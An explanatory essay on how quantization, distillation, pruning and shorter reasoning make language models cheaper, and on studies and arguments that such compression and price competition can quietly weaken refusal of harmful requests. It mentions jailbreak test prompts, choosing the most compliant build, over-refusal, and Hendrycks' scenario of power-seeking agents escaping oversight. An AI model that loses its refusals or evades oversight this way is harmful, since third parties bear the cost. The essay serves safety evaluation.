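# Inference cost pressure and the safety of distilled, quantized and pruned language models

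## How language models are made cheaper to run

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time, where a token is about three quarters of an English word. The network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. A small model such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion weights, and a large one has hundreds of billions. Training produces the weights, and inference is the process of running the finished model to produce output. Inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and Ma and Patterson (2026) argue in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the cost of inference determines whether a model is economically viable.

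Developers and users reduce these costs through compression, meaning any change that makes a model cheaper to run. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits, distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, and pruning removes weights. Developers also shorten the working that reasoning models write out before they answer. Many people use only the cheaper version. According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the model that the developer evaluated, and often a third party made the copy with a single command. People usually check only the copy's capabilities. A copy that still does arithmetic well may no longer refuse to help with a crime. Assessing that risk starts with what each method changes in a model and what it tries to hold constant.

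### What a token costs

Buyers pay by the token, at prices that have fallen steeply, and much of the provider's cost per token comes from moving data. A model first processes the whole prompt in parallel. Then it writes its reply token by token, and for every new token the processor has to fetch the weights from memory all over again. A model of 70 billion weights at the usual 16 bits each fills 140 gigabytes, and *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), a paper on memory hardware, uses it as an example: the processor loads all 140 to produce one token. It does very little with them. *LazyWeights* (2026), on running models on small devices, counts two arithmetic operations per weight, far fewer than a graphics processor (GPU) could perform in the time the weight takes to arrive. (Mixture-of-experts models fetch only some of their weights for each token, but they still have to fetch those.)

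Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes the time per token, in the simplest case of one GPU and short texts, as the larger of two quantities:

time per token = max( N·k / B , 2·N·n / C )

N is the number of weights, k the bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, n the number of requests in progress at once, and C the arithmetic operations per second. For a single user, the first term is much larger. Llama-3.1-8B takes up 16 gigabytes. The L4, a cheap Nvidia data-centre GPU, reads 300 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least 53 milliseconds. Nvidia's much more expensive H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, which reduces the minimum to 4.8 milliseconds.

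A provider with many customers can lower its cost per token by batching requests, because one pass over the weights serves the whole batch. The cost per token falls as the number of requests, n, grows, until arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. This happens at n = k·C/(2B), where k is the number of bytes per weight, C is the number of operations the chip performs per second, and B is the number of bytes it reads per second. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) lists Nvidia's RTX 4090, a desktop card, at 165 trillion operations and one terabyte per second, which puts the limit at 165 simultaneous requests with 16-bit weights. A phone can't save money this way because it has only one user.

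Batching also doesn't reduce reads of the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens of a conversation. Each conversation has its own cache, and the processor rereads it at each step. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 670 gigabytes of weights, *BOOST* (2026) puts the cache at 1 gigabyte per user at 32,000 tokens. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that at long contexts the cache can be as large as the weights or larger.

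Reasoning models make these problems worse because they generate so many tokens. On the L4 above, a 200-token answer from the 8-billion-weight model takes at least 11 seconds. A 5,000-token reasoning trace before the answer adds another four and a half minutes. Running a model can therefore be made cheaper by reducing the bytes read per token and the number of tokens generated per answer.

### Quantization

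A 16-bit weight can take some 65,000 different values. At 4 bits there are only 16 codes, so the quantizer divides the weights into groups and gives each group its own ruler:

w ≈ s·q + b

Each weight w is stored as an integer q from 0 to 15, while the whole group shares the scale s and the offset b. For example, if a group of five weights runs from −0.30 to 0.45, fifteen steps have to cover a range of 0.75, so s is 0.05, and b is the lowest weight, −0.30. Rounding (w − b)/s to the nearest integer gives q.

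| Original weight | (w − b)/s | q | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| −0.11 | 3.8 | 4 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| 0.02 | 6.4 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 0.07 | 7.4 | 7 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 0.45 | 15.0 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step. The step size, s, depends on the largest and smallest weights in the group. If the largest weight had been 1.20, s would have doubled to 0.10, and every weight in between would have been rounded to a coarser grid. Smaller groups limit how many weights an extreme value affects, but they require storing more scales and offsets. An extra bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance of the error by a factor of about four (Kurt, 2026, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*).

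Real groups are larger than five. In a group of 64 weights, the codes take 256 bits and the scale and offset take 16 bits each, for a total of 288 bits, or 4.5 per weight. Groups of 32 would take 5 bits per weight. At 4.5 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights shrinks from 16 gigabytes to 4.5. The time to read the weights falls in proportion, from 53 milliseconds per token to 15 on the L4 and from 4.8 to 1.3 on the H100. The smaller file also fits on a laptop or a good phone, where the original often would not.

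Those times are minimums, and real systems can be much slower. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on an L4 with a single user. Each token took 62.3 milliseconds at 16 bits. At about 4 bits, it took 17.4 milliseconds with one piece of software and 45.2 with another whose routines suit an older generation of chip. On the H100, the 16-bit model used only 27% of the available bandwidth because the overhead of launching each small computation took up much of the total time, so shrinking the weights would save less time there. At the rental rates Chen lists, $0.30 an hour for the L4 and $3.50 for the H100, generating a million tokens for a single user still costs far less on the L4 with 4-bit weights, about $1.45, than on the H100 with 16-bit weights, about $11.45.

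A provider with full batches benefits differently. Software that quantizes only the weights converts them back to 16-bit numbers before multiplying, so it saves no arithmetic. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this limitation of their own method in *GPTQ*. Weight-only quantization does lower the break-even batch on the RTX 4090 from 165 requests to about 46, and it frees memory. Frantar and colleagues fitted OPT-175B, an open model that needs five 80-gigabyte GPUs at 16 bits, onto one GPU at 3 bits.

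Rounding each weight to its nearest code is the obvious rule, and at very low bit widths a poor one. Frantar and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. OPT-175B scored 8.34 at 16 bits and about 7,300 after plain rounding to 3 bits, which amounts to a destroyed model. With GPTQ it scored 8.68. Three approaches account for most of the compressed copies in the studies of refusal:

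- GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time and, after each rounding, adjusts the weights still to come so that the layer's output on sample text stays as close as possible to the original.
- AWQ uses sample text to find the roughly 1% of weight channels that multiply the largest inputs, and scales those weights up before rounding (and their inputs down to match), so that the error is smaller relative to them.
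- llama.cpp, an open program for running models on ordinary computers, uses "K-quant" formats that nest small groups inside blocks of 256 weights, compress the scales as well, and in some variants spend more bits on some parts of the model than on others.

In the name Q4_K_M, 4 is the nominal bit width, K is the family and M is the medium-sized variant. Q4_K_S is slightly smaller and Q5_K_M is larger. The nominal width can understate the actual number of bits per weight. Kurt found that Q4_K_M made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 69.4% smaller, which works out at 4.9 bits per weight. According to the documentation of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, mixing formats inside one model takes slightly more space but gives a much lower error.

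The sample text for GPTQ and AWQ is called calibration data. The term is unrelated to calibrated confidence, the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right. Frantar and colleagues used 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens each from crawled websites, about 262,000 tokens in total. Lin and colleagues used a small set from the Pile, a large public collection of text, to avoid fitting the model to any one subject.

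The choice of calibration text matters more for some quantization methods than for others. Lin and colleagues quantized a model of 6.7 billion weights to 3 bits, using either medical abstracts or emails from the energy company Enron as calibration text, and tested each version on both. When the calibration and test text came from different sources, perplexity was 0.5 to 0.6 points higher under AWQ and 2.3 to 4.9 points higher under GPTQ than when they matched. A quantizer can protect only what is represented in its calibration text, and random web pages contain few conversations in which an assistant refuses a request.

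### Distillation

Quantization keeps the same network but stores its weights at lower precision. Distillation trains a smaller network, the student, to imitate the original, the teacher. At 16 bits per weight, generating each token requires reading 140 gigabytes of weights for a teacher with 70 billion weights, but only 16 gigabytes for a student with 8 billion. The student can still be quantized afterwards.

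The richer form of imitation copies probabilities. At each position a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature T before the conversion flattens the result:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the teacher scores three candidate tokens at 4, 2 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 2 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the student gets a stronger signal about the runners-up. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's r, both at temperature T:

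L = T² · Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / rᵢ)

The sum is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. Flattening the distributions weakens the training signal, and the factor T² compensates for this. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced this method in 2015.

Copying the teacher's full probabilities requires access to its scores, which in practice means owning the teacher or using an open one, but training on its written answers requires only the text. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student to predict those answers token by token. At each position, the student learns from the token the teacher wrote, without seeing the probabilities the teacher gave to other tokens. DeepSeek made its small "R1-Distill" models this way, by training existing Qwen and Llama models on text from R1.

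Both forms of distillation train the student on the teacher's outputs only for prompts that the developer chose. If those prompts are all mathematics and code, the outputs will contain no refusals for the student to copy. Any tendency to refuse that the student has afterwards comes from its training before distillation or from other training.

### Pruning

Pruning shrinks a network by removing parts of it. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero where they seem to matter least. Wanda, a common method, scores each weight by its size times the typical size of the input it multiplies. SparseGPT, like GPTQ, is designed to preserve each layer's output on sample text. Both methods leave zeros scattered through the matrix. GPUs multiply dense blocks of numbers, so a zero takes as long to fetch and multiply as any other number unless special software stores only the remaining weights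 and their positions. As a result, a model with half its weights set to zero often runs no faster on standard hardware.

Semi-structured pruning sets weights to zero in a pattern that hardware can exploit. In the 2:4 pattern, at most two of every four consecutive weights are nonzero. Nvidia GPUs since the Ampere generation of 2020 have circuits that skip these zeros, which can in principle double the rate of arithmetic. Storage for each group of four 16-bit weights also falls from 64 bits to 36, because only two weights and a 2-bit position for each are kept. Structured pruning removes whole rows, attention heads or layers, leaving a smaller dense network that runs faster on any machine.

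The pruning patterns that help hardware most also do the most harm to the model. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, compressed in several ways, on benchmarks including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model solved 76.8% of them. After SparseGPT removed half the weights, the model scored 36.9% without a fixed pattern and 9.3% with the hardware-friendly 2:4 pattern. Quantizing the model to 4 bits with AWQ saved more memory than either, and it still scored 73.3%. This largely explains why quantized models are much more common than pruned ones.

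Structured pruning is now used mainly in combination with distillation. The developer removes parts of the network, then trains the smaller model with the original as teacher. Nvidia used this process to make two Minitron models half the size of Llama-3.1-8B. The one with narrower layers scored 51.6% on GSM8K, and the one with half the layers removed scored 30.0%.

### Shorter reasoning

Halving the length of a reasoning trace at least halves the work of generating it. Shorter traces matter more once the weights are small, because the key-value cache then makes up more of the data read at each step. By Chen's formula, the cache of Llama-3.1-8B grows by 131 kilobytes with every token, so after about 34,000 tokens each step rereads as many bytes of cache as of 4.5-bit weights. Quantizing the weights doesn't shrink the cache. The savings from distillation, quantization and shorter traces multiply.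 An 8-billion-weight student at 4.5 bits reads 31 times fewer bytes of weights per token than its 70-billion-weight teacher at 16 bits, and 62 times fewer per answer if it also reasons half as long.

One route is to train for brevity. In reinforcement learning a model tries problems, receives a reward for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever earned more. A length penalty subtracts something for every token:

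reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − α · (tokens written)

Developers can train a model to use fewer tokens by giving it a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracting a penalty, α, for each token. With α at 0.0001, a correct answer earns 0.4 after 6,000 tokens and 0.8 after 2,000. A wrong answer after 500 tokens earns −0.05, so the model gains nothing by giving up early. L1, one of the methods in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses reinforcement learning to control length. One variant aims for an exact number of tokens, and another stays under a maximum. This kind of training changes the model's weights, so it may also change behaviour unrelated to length.

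Telling a model to write less is free to try and doesn't change its weights. Zeng and colleagues include a baseline that puts "Be concise." in front of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Effort settings, the commercial version, also leave the weights unchanged. The buyer picks low, medium or high effort, or caps the number of tokens the model may use for reasoning, and a model trained with such settings writes more or less accordingly. But a model that reasons less may behave differently if it would have used the reasoning trace to work out that a request was harmful.

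### What safety training adds, and what compression measures

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given, and it will continue a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as a recipe. In safety training, developers then train the model on conversations in which an assistant declines harmful requests and follows the developer's rules. Next, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and developers train the model towards the better one. The most visible result is refusal, a reply that declines the request. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines.

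A model could reach a perfect refusal rate by declining everything, so careful studies also measure over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A typical example is "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. These studies also use jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request, for example as fiction or as a role for the model to play, to get the model to comply where it would otherwise refuse. Kaya's tests include 562 harmful requests, 400 held-out jailbreak prompts, 250 safe questions from a set called XSTest, and 210 harmless requests in the style of jailbreaks.

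Safety training seems to change a model only shallowly, so its effects could in principle be easy to disturb. Kaya draws on two earlier findings. The first is that refusal is decided largely in the first few tokens of a reply, so a model forced to begin with a compliant phrase will often go on to comply. The second is that refusal is mediated by a single direction in the model's activations, the thousands of numbers that pass from layer to layer as it works.

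The usual compression objectives are also almost insensitive to changes in refusal. GPTQ chooses the rounded weights Ŵ to minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖², where W holds a layer's original weights and X its inputs on the calibration text. If the direction that carries refusal is barely active on ordinary web pages, errors in the weights that respond to it add almost nothing to that sum. Two copies with the same total error also get the same score, even though one might refuse more than the original and the other less.

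Likelihood, the probability that a model gives to a reference text, has the same weakness. Suppose that on a harmful request the original model gives 55% to a first token that opens a refusal and 45% to one that opens a compliant reply, and that rounding swaps the two probabilities. A system that always picks the more likely token would now comply, but the logarithm of the refusing token's probability has fallen by only 0.2. Averaged over a test text as long as GPTQ's calibration set, that drop changes the score by less than 0.000001. The lost refusal would be undetectable in the score, because the average shift that Kaya measured for an ordinary 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, on replies to harmless prompts, was 0.038 per token, about 50,000 times as large.

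Compression does not necessarily damage safety. A copy with no error would keep every behaviour of the original, and low error gives some protection, but it does not protect refusal in particular. Distillation on mathematics and a reward for short correct answers do not specifically protect refusal either, because neither objective contains a term that changes when the model stops refusing. According to Zeng and colleagues, compression alters the same parameters that hold what a model learned in safety training, so a model can lose that learning and remain accurate.

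The checks people run after compressing a model mostly leave out safety too. The llama.cpp documentation lists perplexity and KL divergence as the usual measures of what a quantized copy has lost. Kurt scored 13 formats on mathematics, common sense, instruction-following, general knowledge and truthfulness. Q4_K_M averaged 69.15 against 69.47 for the original, which is a fair reason to use it, but none of the tests contains harmful requests for the model to refuse. Frantar and colleagues raised the problem early, in the ethics statement of the GPTQ paper. They wrote that they had studied only standard accuracy measures such as perplexity, and called for a thorough study of how compression affects "secondary measures", particularly bias.

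## The arguments over whether cheap models lose safety

Researchers broadly agree that a compressed model can keep its accuracy while its refusals change. They disagree about how often refusals change, in which direction, and whether the market makes the problem worse. Three positions emerged between June and November 2026, mostly in studies of quantization.

### Three views

One view is that compression preserves what people measure but can lose what they don't, so developers release cheap models with weakened safeguards. People often screen a quantized model for quality first, for example by comparing its answers with reference answers, and test its safety later or not at all. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, criticizes this practice because it makes sense only if stable quality is a sign of stable safety. Kadadekar argues that this link would have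 to hold across model families and quantization methods, and that a quality screen must not approve builds that have stopped refusing. Across 51 combinations of model and format, neither condition was met. A quality screen catches builds that lose both quality and refusals, so Kadadekar worries about "hidden-danger" builds, whose quality holds or even improves while refusal falls sharply.

In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) writes that developers evaluate a model at full precision and apply the result to the compressed version, which hardly anyone rechecks. The compressed models that Ferrara tested still refused harmful requests, but they volunteered stereotypes in about a quarter of their answers to open-ended questions, which the standard checks missed. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), the study behind the article, treats any increase in bias from compression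 as provisional, because one AI judge found an increase while an independent judge found a high but roughly flat rate. The results are good evidence that the usual checks miss this bias, but much weaker evidence that compression makes it worse.

A more optimistic view is that careful compression largely preserves trustworthiness. Haokun Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, scored small language models (SLMs) on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. They found that pruning did harm but quantization did little harm, and they recommend quantizing a larger, reliable model over training a small one from scratch. For example, a model with 1.5 billion weights takes up three gigabytes at full precision, too much for someone with one gigabyte of memory to spare. At 4.5 bits per weight it takes up about 0.84 gigabytes, less than a model with half a billion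 weights at 16 bits. The quantized model could be somewhat worse than its original and still be the most trustworthy one that fits. The benchmark didn't measure refusal, though, so it doesn't directly contradict Kadadekar.

Kaya doubts that quantization has a typical effect. Rounding a model to 4 bits changes its weights in a particular pattern, and Kaya attributes shifts in refusal to that pattern rather than to the number of bits or the size of the error. Of three small models, one became more likely to continue a harmful reply that the tester had begun for it, another complied with fewer jailbreak prompts, and the third showed no significant shift. The model that complied less also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it wasn't simply safer. If Kaya is right, audits can disagree because they cover different builds, and there is no general answer to whether 4-bit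 models refuse less.

The disagreement is more about the diagnosis than about the practical advice. Kadadekar and Kaya both want each build tested directly, and Kadadekar doesn't claim that quality and safety are never correlated. Ferrara doesn't oppose quantization, because it gives capable models to people who can't rent a data centre. Any damage that compression does matters more if competition spreads it.

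### The argument from price pressure

The argument has four premises:

1. Buyers reward low cost at a given level of measured capability.
2. The measures they use omit refusal, calibration and robustness.
3. Cutting costs can change those properties while the measures stay flat.
4. Developers neither repair nor recheck them.

Therefore, widely adopted models drift towards weaker safety.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made an early, general version of the competition argument. Natural selection occurs whenever variants differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions, so traits that help a system spread will become common even if they harm people.

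Cost is a secondary factor in that paper. Hendrycks lists cheapness, along with accuracy and self-preservation, among the traits that help AI agents replace humans and other AIs, and expects companies to remove human oversight in the name of efficiency. But he attributes the erosion of safety to a desire for performance that outweighs the economic incentives to make models safer. His main example is the move from hand-written rules to deep learning, which made systems more capable and harder to inspect. Hendrycks also worries about selfish, power-seeking agents, while those who argue from price pressure use the same mechanism to predict much more modest effects, such as a chatbot that refuses less often.

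Buyers may reward more than low cost and capability. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that selection by people with foresight resembles domestication, and that breeders can select for docility and obedience. Boudry adds in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that companies, regulators and consumers all push for helpful, cooperative systems. This is a serious objection where the buyer is, say, a bank with a reputation to protect. It's weaker when the safety behavior in question is refusal, because an obedient model does what its user asks.

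Boudry also quotes a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who work on evolutionary biology and AI. They point out that selection happens at several stages, so a firm may select for docility while platforms and users later select for something else. Open models fit that description because a developer trains the original to refuse, and then a stranger makes the 4-bit copy that people download. Boudry answers that many selectors with different preferences make it less likely that AI systems will all converge on one type. That eases the fear of a single selfish type, but it doesn't help much if none of the selectors checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

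Kadadekar's results count against the best objection to the premise about measures, which is that a test can track a property without measuring it directly. If refusals broke down only when accuracy fell, an accuracy score would be enough warning. But for every pairing of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two rose and fell together in some of the six models and moved in opposite directions in others. With so few models, two unrelated measures would nearly always give the same mixed result, so this doesn't prove that the relationship reverses from model to model, but an unrelated quality measure would be no use as a safety warning either.

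A single bad build is enough to show that cost-cutting can change safety while the measures stay flat. There is a drift only if such changes are common in the versions people use and mostly for the worse. Lin and colleagues' benchmark suggests that quantization usually changes little, and Kaya's results suggest that the changes have no fixed direction. Kadadekar found large losses, but mostly in AWQ and GPTQ builds. Both Kadadekar and Kaya saw little net change in refusal in llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format.

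Whether a cheap model's safety is rechecked and repaired depends largely on who makes it. A company that distils its own small model can give it safety training afterwards and test the result, but someone who uploads a 4-bit copy of another company's model may do neither. The damage may be repairable, since researchers have proposed quantization methods meant to preserve refusals and others that restore them afterwards. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition is pushing companies towards better alignment, with newer models scoring higher on alignment tests. Those scores are weak evidence about copies that other people make later. Kadadekar and Ferrara both say that people often skip safety retests, which is plausible, but nobody has measured how often.

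### Neglect and selection against

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. They imply that the market doesn't protect refusal, but a property that buyers ignore could get stronger or weaker. A property that costs money or annoys users is more likely to weaken, because buyers and developers have a reason to prefer less of it.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to extend natural selection beyond biology, separates the two cases. Let z be a model's refusal rate before compression, Δz the change that compression makes to it, and w the number of people who adopt the compressed version. If every model starts with equal weight, the average refusal rate that users encounter changes by

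Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄

A bar marks an average, and Cov and E are the covariance and mean across models. The covariance term is negative when models that refuse less attract more users, which is selection against refusal. The other term is the average change from compression, with each model weighted by its users.

Suppose model A refuses 90% of harmful requests and model B refuses 80%, for an average of 85%.

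| What happens | Users of A and B | Refusal after compression, A and B | Average across users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers ignore refusal; compression lowers A and raises B by 5 points | 1,000 and 1,000 | 85% and 85% | 85% |
| Buyers ignore refusal; compression lowers both by 5 points | 1,000 and 1,000 | 85% and 75% | 80% |
| Buyers prefer the model that refuses less; compression changes nothing | 500 and 1,500 | 90% and 80% | 82.5% |

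When buyers ignore refusal, the effect on safety depends on whether compression tends to make models refuse harmful requests less often. If it does, models will become less safe on average even if no one intends it. If losses in some builds cancel gains in others, models will become less predictable but no less safe on average. Ferrara criticizes this kind of neglect, arguing that quantizers don't protect fairness because it is "not in the objective".

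Hendrycks argues that competition selects against scruples. An agent that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it will tend to outperform the more scrupulous agent and spread. Pressure to reduce inference costs is one reason training might select against refusal. Suppose a reasoning model is trained with a penalty of 0.0001 per token. If it spends 300 tokens considering whether a request is harmful, it loses 0.03 of reward, and if all the training problems are harmless mathematics, that checking never increases its reward.

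The other reason is that refusals annoy people. Boudry describes current models as sometimes "annoyingly risk-averse", and a user whose harmless question is refused may well switch to another model. Some of this pressure is healthy because it discourages over-refusal. But a buyer who just wants fewer refusals has little reason to keep the ones that protect other people.

Refusal is harder to improve through competition than calibration or robustness. When a model is confidently wrong, or fails because of a typo, the buyer is usually harmed and would have a reason to pay for a better model if they could see the difference. When a model helps someone commit a crime, most of the harm falls on other people. Publishing test results could therefore lead to better calibration and robustness, but publishing refusal results would also show people who dislike refusals which versions to choose.

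Random changes can also allow this kind of selection. Suppose the refusal rates of ten builds of a model differ from the original's by independent, normally distributed amounts, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average the builds refuse as often as the original, but someone looking for a compliant model could use only the most compliant of the ten, which would be expected to refuse about 8 points less.

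### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to several factual questions:

- Does ordinary quantization lower refusal on average, or does it only scatter builds in both directions? Kadadekar's results point towards losses in some common formats, and Kaya's towards scatter.
- Do the losses persist in larger models? Kadadekar tested nothing above the 7-billion class, and Ferrara found that refusal held steady in a model with 27 billion weights.
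- Do good scores on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness go with intact refusals? If they don't, Lin and colleagues may be right about trustworthiness as they measured it without settling whether a quantized large model refuses more reliably than a small one of the same file size.
- Do distillation, pruning and shorter reasoning have more consistent effects than quantization? Random errors the size of 4-bit rounding had almost no average effect on refusal in Kaya's tests, but training on thousands of answers that never contain a refusal could well push a model in one direction.
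- Do buyers notice safety when they choose a model, and if they do, do they reward it or avoid it?
- How often do the people who make the cheap version test its safety again, and do the available repairs work?

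## Price pressure and whether buyers' choices register safety

Spending data from 2026 support the premise that buyers reward low cost, though the evidence is stronger for some buyers than for others. The public rankings buyers use mostly leave out safety, but it's harder to check whether the private tests that companies run before choosing a model do too.

### How fast prices have fallen

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimate in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and late 2025. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the price per token, so long reasoning traces count towards the cost. The rate of decline varied a lot with the level of performance. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of scores in the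 highest band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. For software engineering, they had only 21 data points, too few to establish that the price fell at all.

The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 beat its score on the same science questions at 12 cents per million. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest drops were recent and might not last. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower partly because they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use and partly because their data start later.

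List prices within a tier fall more slowly than the price of a given level of performance, because each generation of cheap models is also better than the last. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compiled 62 prices from 2020 to 2026. Prices halved about every 13 months for models that cost less than 50 cents per million input tokens, and about every 19 months for mid-priced models. Prices for the most expensive models showed no reliable trend. Moving down a tier therefore tends to save a larger share of the price than it used to.

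Prices may have fallen for reasons other than model compression. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and adjusted for cheaper hardware. The remaining price decline was about threefold a year, which they attributed to better algorithms. They suggest that distillation may be one reason prices fell fastest for the strongest models, but they didn't test this.

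OpenAI's recent price cuts are just as hard to interpret. In July 2026 it lowered the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. *OpenAI突然宣布：GPT-5.6大幅降价，2折起售* (江, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the day before, OpenAI had announced a 20% lower cost of serving models and at least 15% more efficient token generation. Even if these two gains multiply, they save only roughly 30%. The rest of the cut could have come from a thinner profit margin, compression or something else, and outsiders can't tell which from the price.

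### What businesses did in 2026

Ramp, which runs corporate cards and bill payments for American businesses, can see what its customers spend. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the effective price per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. The share of tokens going to frontier models, the strongest and most expensive ones, fell from 53% in August to 45% within weeks. That share was still higher than at the start of July, so the drop shows that firms can switch to cheaper models quickly, but not that they are steadily moving away from frontier models.

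The average price has probably fallen more because of price cuts than because of buyers switching to cheaper models. If frontier models cost $1.00 per million tokens and all others cost 40 cents, a drop in frontier use from 53% to 45% would lower the average only from 72 cents to 67.

OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and that of the mid-tier GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Cuts Prices on Select Models to Make High-Volume Work Economical* (2026). Luna's output price fell to $1.20 per million tokens, which implies that it had been $6. In September, OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6 Luna, at 50 cents (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Anthropic responded in October by launching Haiku 5.5 and cutting prices 90% to match Luna, according to *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026).

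Companies are also setting defaults that keep employees away from frontier models, and more of them use Terra and Anthropic's mid-tier Sonnet, according to Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). In NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, Flo Crivello, who runs the startup Lindy, recalls that Lindy's Anthropic bill had grown larger than its payroll for more than two dozen employees. In June 2026 Lindy moved all its traffic to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4, which was ten times cheaper, a move Crivello called "a very, very simple business decision."

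Larger companies have mostly mixed cheap and expensive models. Gergely describes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, how Uber halved its cost per AI session. Uber benchmarks models every week on its own work, gives smaller jobs to cheaper models and sets advanced ones to medium effort by default. AT&T cut the cost of some tasks by as much as 56% and measured a 2% loss of quality. Pinterest's open models cost less than 8% as much per transaction as comparable closed ones. These results cover cost and work quality, and none of the companies gives a refusal rate.

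Uber's weekly tests probably catch some robustness failures, because a model that breaks down on real code produces bad reviews that someone notices. They would be much less likely to catch a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests, because engineers at work seldom ask for help with a crime.

Routing could make that gap matter more. Routers send easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to powerful models. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) describes this as a way for companies to control their bills. But a harmful request can be short and easy to answer, and a router that sorts requests only by difficulty would send it to the cheapest model, even if that model is bad at refusing.

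Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, gives the most recent figures, from November. The average price per million tokens fell another 21% in a month, but frontier models' share of spending rose slightly, from 67.7% to 69.5%. Their share of use could still be much lower. If frontier models cost three times as much per token as other models, for example, 45% of the tokens would account for 71% of spending.

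### Why bills rise while token prices fall

A bill is the price per token times the number of tokens, so it rises if use grows enough to outweigh the fall in price. If the price halves and use triples, the bill rises by half. In October, total AI spending on Ramp rose 1.65% even though prices were falling. If the 21% price drop covered the same month and the same purchases, customers must have used about 29% more tokens.

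The growth is much larger over a longer period. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026) reports that average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. A consultant at Bain told O'Brien that token costs at the large companies Bain advises have doubled almost every other month. A company paying $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers spends $4 million a month.

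This is partly because people use the savings to do more. In *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz describes this pattern at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, where costs stayed flat while token use grew exponentially. Stronger models also use more tokens on each problem. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, even though the price of reaching any given score fell, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Companies can therefore feel more pressure to economize even in a year when prices fall sharply.

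Token prices also leave out failed work. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that buyers want the most work completed per dollar, and proposes a different measure:

cost per completed task = (tokens in × price in + tokens out × price out) × expected attempts

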